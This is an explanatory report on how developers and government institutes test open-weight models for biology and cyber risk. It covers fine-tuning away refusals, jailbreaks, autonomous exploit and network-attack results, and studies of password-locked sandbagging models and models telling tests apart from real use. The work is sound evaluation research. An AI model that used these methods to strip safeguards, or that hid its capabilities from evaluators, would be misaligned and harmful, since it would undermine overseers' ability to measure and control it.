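Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that performed similarly on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not reduced o4-mini's biology data as it had for gpt-oss. The researchers removed refusals from o4-mini with the same training mixture they had used for gpt-oss, then gave both models biology tests. They expected o4-mini to do better, but the two did about equally well.

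OpenAI concluded that reducing the biology data had not been an easy way to improve safety. It also suggested, more tentatively, that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on additional biology text.

The first conclusion is reasonable for this particular reduction and these tests, but the experiment doesn't show that filtering fails in general. Halving some datasets still leaves half their material, and a model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it. To isolate the effect of filtering, OpenAI would have had to train two otherwise identical models, one on the full data and one on filtered data, but it compared two existing models that also differed in other ways.

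The second conclusion is weaker. If the filter removed little that the tests measure, restoring the same data would add little to the scores, but other biology text might add more. Wallace and colleagues list as a limitation that further pretraining could raise the model's abilities, for example by restoring documents that the filter had removed. Many harmful abilities depend on broad knowledge, which reinforcement learning on a small set of tasks does not supply well.

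### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in areas such as cryptography, the analysis of unfamiliar programs and attacks on web applications. Some challenges were at high school or university level, and others had no assigned level. The model worked in a terminal with common security tools and could also browse the web.

Each model made 16 attempts at every challenge, from which the researchers calculated pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. After training, the model scored slightly higher on the held-back professional challenges, but still within the confidence interval of the original model's score. According to OpenAI's model card, the trained version scored three points below o3.

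The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must combine several steps into a complete attack. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium, and all five are simpler than a real company's network. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without help.

The two documents differ on whether any model succeeded with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which suggests that some then succeeded. In the model card, OpenAI states that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". The testers also ran a third condition, in which they gave the model part of the solution code, and the paper may count that as a hint. Both documents report that no model could carry out any of these attacks without help.

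Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for cybersecurity, but they expected a professional to solve all five ranges and most of the capture-the-flag challenges. They treated poor performance as a strong sign that a model lacked skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own, but good performance would not have shown that the model had reached the High capability level.

#### Why training helped so little

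Removing refusals and giving the model a browser had helped most in biology, but they helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Even after training, the model did not try to use the browser in 74% of attempts, and it found information that helped it make progress in only 4%. A second model classified the attempts, so these percentages may contain some errors.

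Wallace and colleagues also looked at why attempts failed, and most of the problems had little to do with security. The model was wrong about how long its tools would run, wasted time on slow commands, misused tools, ignored hints, abandoned promising approaches too early or guessed the answer. These are weaknesses in agentic ability, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps with tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this, so the researchers were not surprised that training on 264 more challenges made little difference.

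OpenAI's explanation fits the failures it reported, but the company did not test it directly. It could have improved the model's general agentic skills and checked whether its cybersecurity scores rose. The training set may also have been too small or too narrow. It contained many cryptography challenges but no real-world zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about).

If this explanation is right, the cybersecurity result could soon be out of date. A new open-weight model with better general agentic skills might do much better on these tests without extra training in hacking. An attacker might then gain more by waiting for the next release than by spending heavily on fine-tuning gpt-oss.

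#### Other ways to raise the score

The alternatives to reinforcement learning made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a forerunner of o3 did not help, even when gpt-oss first reworded the solutions in its own style. Neither this method nor best-of-k selection improved the score by more than four points, and the researchers concluded that neither would bring gpt-oss up to o3's level. Differences this small are hard to interpret because some confidence intervals are several points wide.

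Simply retrying would help more, but the paper is inconsistent about the target. In the text, the researchers estimate that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts. In a graph caption, they write that reaching a "50% professional human level" would take hundreds. By their formula, 50% would take at most half as many attempts as 75%, or about 184, and fewer still if retries bring diminishing returns, as they assume. The caption is also hard to reconcile with their statement that they had no human baseline.

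### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out everything gpt-oss could do. Their training dataset was small and covered only some of the relevant skills. They gave the model only basic tools, while other researchers have improved results with software that tracks progress and divides work among several copies of a model. They also did not try further pretraining or combining gpt-oss with other models.

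Only gpt-oss received malicious fine-tuning, which complicates the comparison with rival models. Wallace and colleagues argue that most differences in the setup favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still scored higher was probably more capable. A higher score for gpt-oss does not show that it was more capable, because the extra training and tools could have caused the difference.

Test scores also leave out things that matter to an attacker. Models with similar scores may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune, how much they cost to run, and how often they hallucinate, or make up false information. Hallucination is a serious problem for a novice who cannot spot the errors. Wallace and colleagues mention these factors but did not measure them for the comparison.

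### METR's review

Before the gpt-oss experiments, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang for advice on its methods. These outside reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from a trial in which OpenAI had maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. They also had a one-hour session to question the researchers. METR (2025) published its account of the review in October.

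OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, aimed to draw out more dangerous capability or add tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or advise on whether OpenAI should release it.

OpenAI's definition of the attacker also excluded some possibilities. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Someone else could then misuse that model even if they lacked the skill or money to make it. The study does not show how dangerous such a model might be.

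#### Which recommendations OpenAI adopted

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It asked OpenAI to:

- check the ProtocolQA results more thoroughly;
- train on biology material closer to that test;
- show how scores changed with more computing power at answer time;
- state its assumptions about attackers with few resources;
- separate refusals from lack of ability;
- publish clear criteria for calling a model High.

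METR judged that OpenAI had carried out the first five and partly addressed the last. Some changes were substantial. For example, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated what models could do, then retested all the models.

METR and OpenAI give different totals for the recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR's table lists eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented, but METR also writes that, in the model card, OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. The card's figure of nine actually covers all three reviewers. OpenAI states there that it received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

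OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations, none of which is among METR's six. One was to have models in every test generate several candidate answers or steps and select the best. OpenAI had tried this in some experiments and expected little benefit from rerunning the others with it. Another was to measure how much an open-weight model could help by answering questions that a closed model refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless test questions, so the measurement would reveal little.

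The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it is an imperfect representation of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured a skill the other tests did not. That decision mattered because ProtocolQA was unusually important to the judgement about o3.

#### The unpublished thresholds

According to METR, o3 had exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. It later fell short on TroubleshootingBench too. A model could therefore exceed most of the expert baselines without counting as High, and METR wanted to know what combination of results would be enough.

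On the tacit-knowledge test, o3 scored above the 80th-percentile expert, who got 63%, but below the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answers. Whether o3 "beat the experts" therefore depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. Without knowing that, a reader cannot tell how close o3 was to the High threshold, or how far the fine-tuned gpt-oss was from it.

OpenAI told METR that it reaches these decisions through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threats, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them, explain the reasons for them or describe how it had registered them.

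Pre-registration, which means fixing the standard before seeing the results, prevents a developer from moving the threshold after a model scores higher than expected. But if the threshold stays secret, outsiders can't confirm that the developer set it in advance. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for using judgement, because no small set of tests can capture every way a model might be dangerous. It could still publish the scores that would normally lead it to classify a model as High and explain any exceptions.

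In the model card, OpenAI lists METR's request as implemented, saying it had clarified its criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR was not fully satisfied. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post about the disagreement. The post is incomplete because METR removed, at OpenAI's request, a passage comparing how the published paper and an earlier draft treated the thresholds. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

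METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next, but it recognizes that this is difficult when new tests keep appearing. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

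## Who else tests open-weight models this way, and what have they found?

Expert groups now recommend roughly what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues would require such tests before release.

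Several prominent testers have modified the models less, or not at all. Before publishing its Inkling models in July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines tested them with their refusals removed, but it describes no training to make them more capable at dangerous tasks. British and American government institutes tested leading Chinese open-weight models without modifying them, and Meta did the same with a coding model of its own.

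A test of an unmodified model can still be informative if the model attempts the tasks. If refusals didn't lower the model's score, removing them can't raise it, and only capability training, better tools or more attempts could. To interpret the score, readers need to know how often the model refused.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines runs Tinker, a service that customers use to fine-tune models. The company released Inkling on July 15, 2026, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on July 30. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant "to elicit worst-case capabilities".

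For the fine-tuning study, the company trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. It then used its own tests to measure their dual-use skills in cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It reports that the variants provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company mentions no human participants, so it seems to have inferred the lack of uplift from test scores.

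Thinking Machines only removed Inkling's refusals. OpenAI, which it credits with the framework for its study, also trained gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, but Thinking Machines doesn't mention any similar training in its Inkling post. An attacker with the weights could do that training, and customising the model is one of the main things Thinking Machines wants legitimate users to do. The study therefore estimates what Inkling can already do without refusals, which may be less than the worst case.

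The company published no scores for the modified variants and did not describe the training data, the computing power or the assumed attacker. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds only that the "refusal-suppressed variants" were intended to estimate the model's latent capability. Without scores from before and after the fine-tuning, a reader can't rule out that it damaged the model. Damage like that seen in the Llama 3 models could have hidden a dangerous skill.

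The card gives detailed refusal scores for the released version. On the adversarial part of the FORTRESS safety benchmark, where higher scores are safer, Inkling got 78.0%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra got 77.6%, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai 71.3%, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 54.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%. All these scores are for models with their refusals in place, and Thinking Machines published no such scores for the modified variants.

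The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, which is still plausible for cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 was already public and scored well above Inkling on two tests of coding and computer use (82.7% to 63.8% on Terminal Bench and 62.1% to 54.3% on SWE-Bench Pro), so an attacker looking for a hacking assistant would probably start with it. Coding scores are much weaker evidence about biology, where specialised knowledge matters more.

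Hardware also affects who could misuse the models. Inkling at full precision needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory, or eight Nvidia B300 processors. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), a compressed version of Inkling-Small runs on one such processor, and Inkling-Small scores slightly higher than Inkling on the same two coding tests. Releasing Inkling-Small therefore made about the same coding ability available to people with far less equipment. The company writes that it considered whether accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use, but doesn't explain how it weighed this.

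#### The four outside testers

Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide. Apollo Research tested for loss-of-control behaviour such as scheming and sabotage.

FAR.AI covered CBRN and cybersecurity. It had developed the Safety Gap Toolkit, so it would have been well placed to compare Inkling with and without its refusals, but the company does not state whether FAR.AI received the modified variants. The company summarises the findings of all four organisations in a single sentence, reporting that they found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow and, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models.

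### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In July 2026, it published a long report on GLM-5.2 and assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK institute also published its own study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither organization fine-tuned any of these models, but both described their tests in much more detail than Thinking Machines did.

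#### Exploit development

Both institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 relied heavily on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark has 16 markers of progress, from reaching the faulty code to being able to run any program on the target (arbitrary code execution). The score is the share of available markers that the model reaches across all 41 vulnerabilities.

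In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's score reflects progress on the earlier stages of an attack. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious stage, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, whereas the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average.

CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% (±0.9 points) on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment gives 24%. Small changes in the setup may explain a difference of this size, so it is safer to compare the two models using only the joint assessment's figures.

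#### An attack on a simulated network

The institutes also used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the other nine reached about step 15 on average. This result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

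This is a notable change from August 2025, when gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's five cyber ranges without help, even after malicious fine-tuning, although the comparison is loose because the ranges differ. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gives it initial network access and tells it to attack. The range used to test Kimi K3 has no active defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and was deliberately built with a route to the goal, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

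#### Safeguards and test conditions

Closed models usually have both model-level safeguards, which are refusals that developers train into the weights, and system-level safeguards, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. The developer can switch off the system-level safeguards without altering the model. For the assessment of Kimi K3, the institutes tested the US closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so that blocked requests wouldn't lower the scores.

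That makes the comparison of skill fairer, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave such filters out. But the public versions of the US models have these filters, so a criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a public closed model that is better at hacking. The published gap in skill doesn't measure this difference in access.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. Removing its refusals would probably have raised these scores only a little, though capability training might have raised them more. The institutes published their first results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights, according to Forkast. They say they ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted, and they call the results preliminary.

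For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It could have altered the weights to remove the model's refusals, but it left them in place and states that it tested no model without them. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone.

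CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals before testing it, and how much this matters depends on the task. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of its ten exploit-development tasks. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only compliance and detail on these questions, not accuracy, so its report contains no measure of how much GLM-5.2 could help with a biological weapon, even in its released form.

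CAISI also found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The same problem may affect the gpt-oss study, because Wallace and colleagues jailbroke the rival open-weight models instead of fine-tuning them. If so, the rivals' scores understated their capabilities.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models may be able to do in some months what closed models can do now, so the institutes also estimate the lag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about equally well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On "The Last Ones", it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5,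 released nearly seven months earlier.

The institute concludes that the lag is four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the result from the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The institute also can't tell whether a model stops partway through an attack because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

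CAISI also matches GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6. It combines results from several benchmarks with a statistical model in which both models and tasks have scores on one scale. On the scale of its published chart, the probability that a model solves a task is:

probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the model's capability score minus the task's difficulty score. If the two scores are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. A model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds, or about a 91% chance, on the same task. GLM-5.2's position on the scale is based on several benchmarks, but UK AISI and CAISI had only ExploitBench for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's position is less certain.

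These estimates of the lag apply to unmodified models. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it thinks it "likely slightly underestimates" their maximum capability, though it did not measure by how much. The gpt-oss results are some evidence that the underestimate is slight, since cybersecurity training barely improved that model. But OpenAI attributed this to gpt-oss's weak agentic skills, and a model that plans better might gain more from the same training. Even a prompt can change the results, as CAISI found when GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without one that Z.ai recommends.

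Refusals barely affected the British tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, and the researchers simply asked again.

Lower prices could narrow the gap for an attacker who can afford many attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimates that a full run on the cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. This would help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeded, but on average it did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the frontier of cyber capability.

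### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity and biology tasks through Z.ai's API, so it did not alter the weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI judged the model to be a few months behind two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark.

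SaferAI found no refusals, whereas GLM-5.2 declined most of CAISI's 30 hacking requests, but the two organisations asked for different things. CAISI wrote those requests to have a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 did not decline CAISI's exploit-development tasks, which lacked that framing. An attacker can usually avoid stating a malicious purpose, so SaferAI's result is probably closer to what an attacker would experience. The setups also differed, and CAISI warns that a developer's API may give different results from downloaded weights, especially in tests of safeguards.

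If a model refuses nothing, removing its refusals should barely change its score. SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 may therefore give about the same results as a test with refusals removed, even though nobody modified the model. It still doesn't measure what capabilities an attacker could add by training the model in biology or hacking.

Sometimes the developer does that training itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, specifically for cybersecurity. In August 2026, the company announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks. It planned to test and strengthen its safety controls during the delay, while giving selected security partners access to the model. A test of GLM-5.3 as released would already measure much of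 the skill that OpenAI had to train into gpt-oss, although an outsider might improve the model further.

### Meta and other developers

Meta explains more openly than most developers why it did not fine-tune its model before testing it for dangerous capabilities. Its Code World Model (CWM) is an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters for writing and reasoning about computer code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM with three open-weight models from 2025: gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

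That assumption doesn't justify leaving it out, because such a user can download a copy that an expert has already modified. Meta accepts that a fuller evaluation of offensive cyber skills would include malicious fine-tuning and plans to add it to future reports.

CWM performed about as well as the other models or worse on most of the cybersecurity tests. With ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges in the public benchmark Cybench, CWM solved 10 and the others solved between 7 and 11. On 12 private challenges that required breaking into programs, CWM solved one and none of the others solved more than two. None of the models took over any of ten practice machines, even though Meta told them which types of vulnerability were present and supplied the result of any step they failed. Meta also found that CWM did no better than the others in chemistry and biology, and concluded that releasing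 it was unlikely to increase the risk meaningfully.

Refusals may have affected some of these results. Meta noticed several "soft refusals" by gpt-oss, in which the model outlined a strategy for a challenge but didn't carry it out. Meta suggests this may help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hard Cybench challenges, while each of the other models solved one in eight. If refusals lowered gpt-oss's scores, CWM looked stronger by comparison than it really was, which strengthens Meta's conclusion.

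The conclusion also depends on how the models would respond to fine-tuning. Meta compared unmodified models, which is enough only if fine-tuning would improve them all by similar amounts. CWM specialises in code, so fine-tuning it for hacking might improve it more than a general model, or less if its earlier training had already taught it most of what it could learn. Finding out would require fine-tuning the models and testing them again.

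Public summaries of other recent models give much less information. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta on August 10. Meta's information page for the model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks among those the company considered, and rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate at most. That rating is hard to interpret without knowing whether Meta tested a version that no longer refused harmful requests. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, has only a short safety statement. Inkling's model card gives refusal scores for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but only for the released version.

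### What can be compared

The table includes OpenAI's study of gpt-oss for reference.

| Tester | Model | Modification | Domains | Main result | What the tester published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Refusals removed, then trained for skill | Biology, cybersecurity | Below OpenAI's "High" level | Scores and most of the method, but not the thresholds or modified weights |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, Inkling-Small | Refusals removed | CBRN, cybersecurity | No material added risk | Conclusions, but no scores for the modified models |
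| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | None | Cybersecurity | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best US models | Scores and test conditions |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | None | Cybersecurity skill; compliance in cybersecurity and biology | Cyber skill similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Scores, settings and a statement that refusals remained in place |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | None | Cybersecurity | Four to seven months behind closed models | Scores, costs and limitations |
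| SaferAI, as reported by The Next Web | GLM-5.2 | None; used the developer's API | Cybersecurity, biology | A few months behind closed models, with no refusals | An evaluation report |
| Meta | Code World Model | None | Cybersecurity, chemistry, biology | No better overall than open-weight models from 2025 | Scores, settings and its reason for not fine-tuning |

Comparisons between models on the same test are the most reliable. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both ExploitBench and the simulated network, and the same institutes tested both models. CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. They used partly different tasks, so their agreement makes that estimate more credible than either result alone would.

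Scores from different tests are much harder to compare. Meta gave models 15 minutes for each attempt at a hacking challenge, CAISI allowed up to 300 messages for each ExploitBench task, and UK AISI let a model process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) in each run on the simulated network. A model's rank could depend on these limits as much as on its skill. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both removed refusals from their models, gpt-oss and Inkling, but the modified versions can't be compared because Thinking Machines published no scores for its own.

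The table also can't show how much extra training would add to the capabilities of a model from 2026. OpenAI measured that effect on gpt-oss, which performed poorly at long tasks with tools. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are much better at such tasks, but the government institutes tested them only without extra training.

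## Does fine-tuning reveal the worst a model could do?

OpenAI used the term "worst-case" in the title of its gpt-oss study, and Thinking Machines used it for its own test of Inkling, but no test can fully establish the worst a model could do. If a fine-tuned model solves a task, someone else with the same weights could get it to do so too, whereas a failure shows only that the testers' own data, methods and budget were not enough.

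### Lower and upper bounds

Let S(m) be a model's true score on a test after some modification m. The worst case is the highest value of S(m) over every modification that anyone could make. Testers try only some of them, so

best score among the modifications tried ≤ worst case

The testers' result is therefore a lower bound. The real worst case may equal it or exceed it, but can't be below it.

Fine-tuning can miss the worst a model could do even when the testers are better equipped than nearly all attackers, as OpenAI was when it trained gpt-oss with its most effective internal methods. Testers try a few ideas for a limited time, while attackers can keep trying for years after a release, and only one of them has to find something better. As an invented example, if 50 groups work on a model and each has an independent 5% chance of beating the testers' best method, the probability that at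 least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Real groups copy each other's ideas, which lowers that figure, but a group that succeeds can publish its model for everyone else.

A strong test can still give a rough upper bound on what weaker attackers, such as the novices Wallace and colleagues mention, could do, unless they have a model that experts have fine-tuned.

Testers normally can't tell how far their lower bound falls short, because nobody knows the best the model could do. Some researchers have got around this by building hidden abilities into models.

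### Models trained to hide a skill

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained capable models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker one. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without using the password. They knew how well each model did with the password, so they could see how much of the ability came back:

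share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For example, if a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 65% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 45 of the 50 percentage points that were hidden, or 90%. Nobody can do this calculation for gpt-oss or Inkling, because neither has an equivalent of the score with the password.

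The main experiments covered writing code, solving mathematics problems, criticizing faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

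The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, no matter how many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

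They also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when testers can recognize a good answer but can't supply one. It recovered most of the coding ability because the model sometimes answered correctly even while locked, which gave the training something to build on. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that few attempts earned any reward. A locked model that produced random text learned nothing. Testers who rely on reinforcement learning could therefore mistake a lack of early successes for a lack of ability. This risk applies to tasks like OpenAI's cyber ranges, where every unaided model scored zero and training would start with no successes to reward.

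Skills that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to recover than locked ones. In an experiment with very small models, those that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their method covers only skills that a model already has and could show in response to the right prompt. It can't measure how much new skill an attacker could add with tools or a very large training run. The experiments are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can undo refusals and other forms of concealment, but they provide little evidence about capability training.

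#### Harder locks and a second look at steering

Later researchers made password locks harder to remove. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared several ways of recovering hidden skills, including from "circuit-broken" models. These models are first password-locked, then trained further so that their internal processing, as well as their answers, differs when the password is absent (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

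*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter's team found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills, though only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes as it runs but not its weights, failed. The team recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then developed a version of steering that recovered 94–101% of the hidden multiple-choice performance on eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, as much as fine-tuning did. (A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than with the password.) Earlier attempts had pushed the relevant internal value in the right direction, but not past the threshold at which the lock opened. A tester in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that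 steering could not unlock such models, and would have been proved wrong a year later. The new version still failed on circuit-broken models.

This comparison is somewhat biased in favor of steering. Le and colleagues needed a few examples of each model behaving honestly, and they used the password to get these from the password-locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need a method for recovering the hidden capability.

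Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. If a model does badly on a test because it recognizes it as one, fine-tuning the model on good answers may reveal capabilities that prompting misses.

### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried yet

A password lock is artificial, but developers might actually use unlearning, which is training intended to erase particular knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made or collected 65 versions of one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. They then attacked every version with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or the model's internal activity.

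Testing with prompts alone could be very misleading. The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26%, about what guessing would produce. The best prompt attack raised the score to 28%, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that modified the model raised it to 66%, from 26%.

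Che and colleagues also tested whether testers could modify a model to gauge the risk from prompt attacks they hadn't thought of. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute then ran a private attack whose details most of the researchers did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

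Other modifications were better predictors of which versions would be most vulnerable. For example, versions that were easier to attack by fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to be easier to attack through prompts. When the researchers used four other attacks to predict the results of the worst prompt attack, allowing modifications among the four modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

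Le and colleagues describe results like these as "upper-bound estimates". They are upper bounds only relative to prompt attacks, and even there the bound failed on one version in the main experiment and on five with the private attack. The study did not test whether a better-funded fine-tuning effort would recover more. All 65 versions came from the same small model, and most were successive checkpoints from a few training runs, so they are far from 65 independent confirmations. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama 3 that other people had fine-tuned, most of them to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts.

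A fine-tuning test can therefore give the developer of a closed model a safety margin, much as engineers test a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry. The developer of an open-weight model gets no such margin, because attackers can fine-tune the model too.

### What a small budget buys

A failed attempt to draw out a dangerous capability shows only that the resources used were not enough, so some researchers fix a budget in advance and measure what an attacker can achieve with it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36. The attacker started with a 32-billion-parameter open-weight coding model from Alibaba. The final test was a set of 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a contest for high-school students.

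The researchers compared five ways of using the budget. The attacker could make more attempts, allow more steps in each attempt, have the model revise its instructions after a failure, redesign the software around the model, or fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside information.

The unimproved system solved 58% of the challenges on a single attempt. Revising its instructions was the best use of the eight-hour budget and raised its success rate to above 81%. Fine-tuning also helped, but preparing and checking the fine-tuned model took 7.1 of the eight hours, which left little for further attempts.

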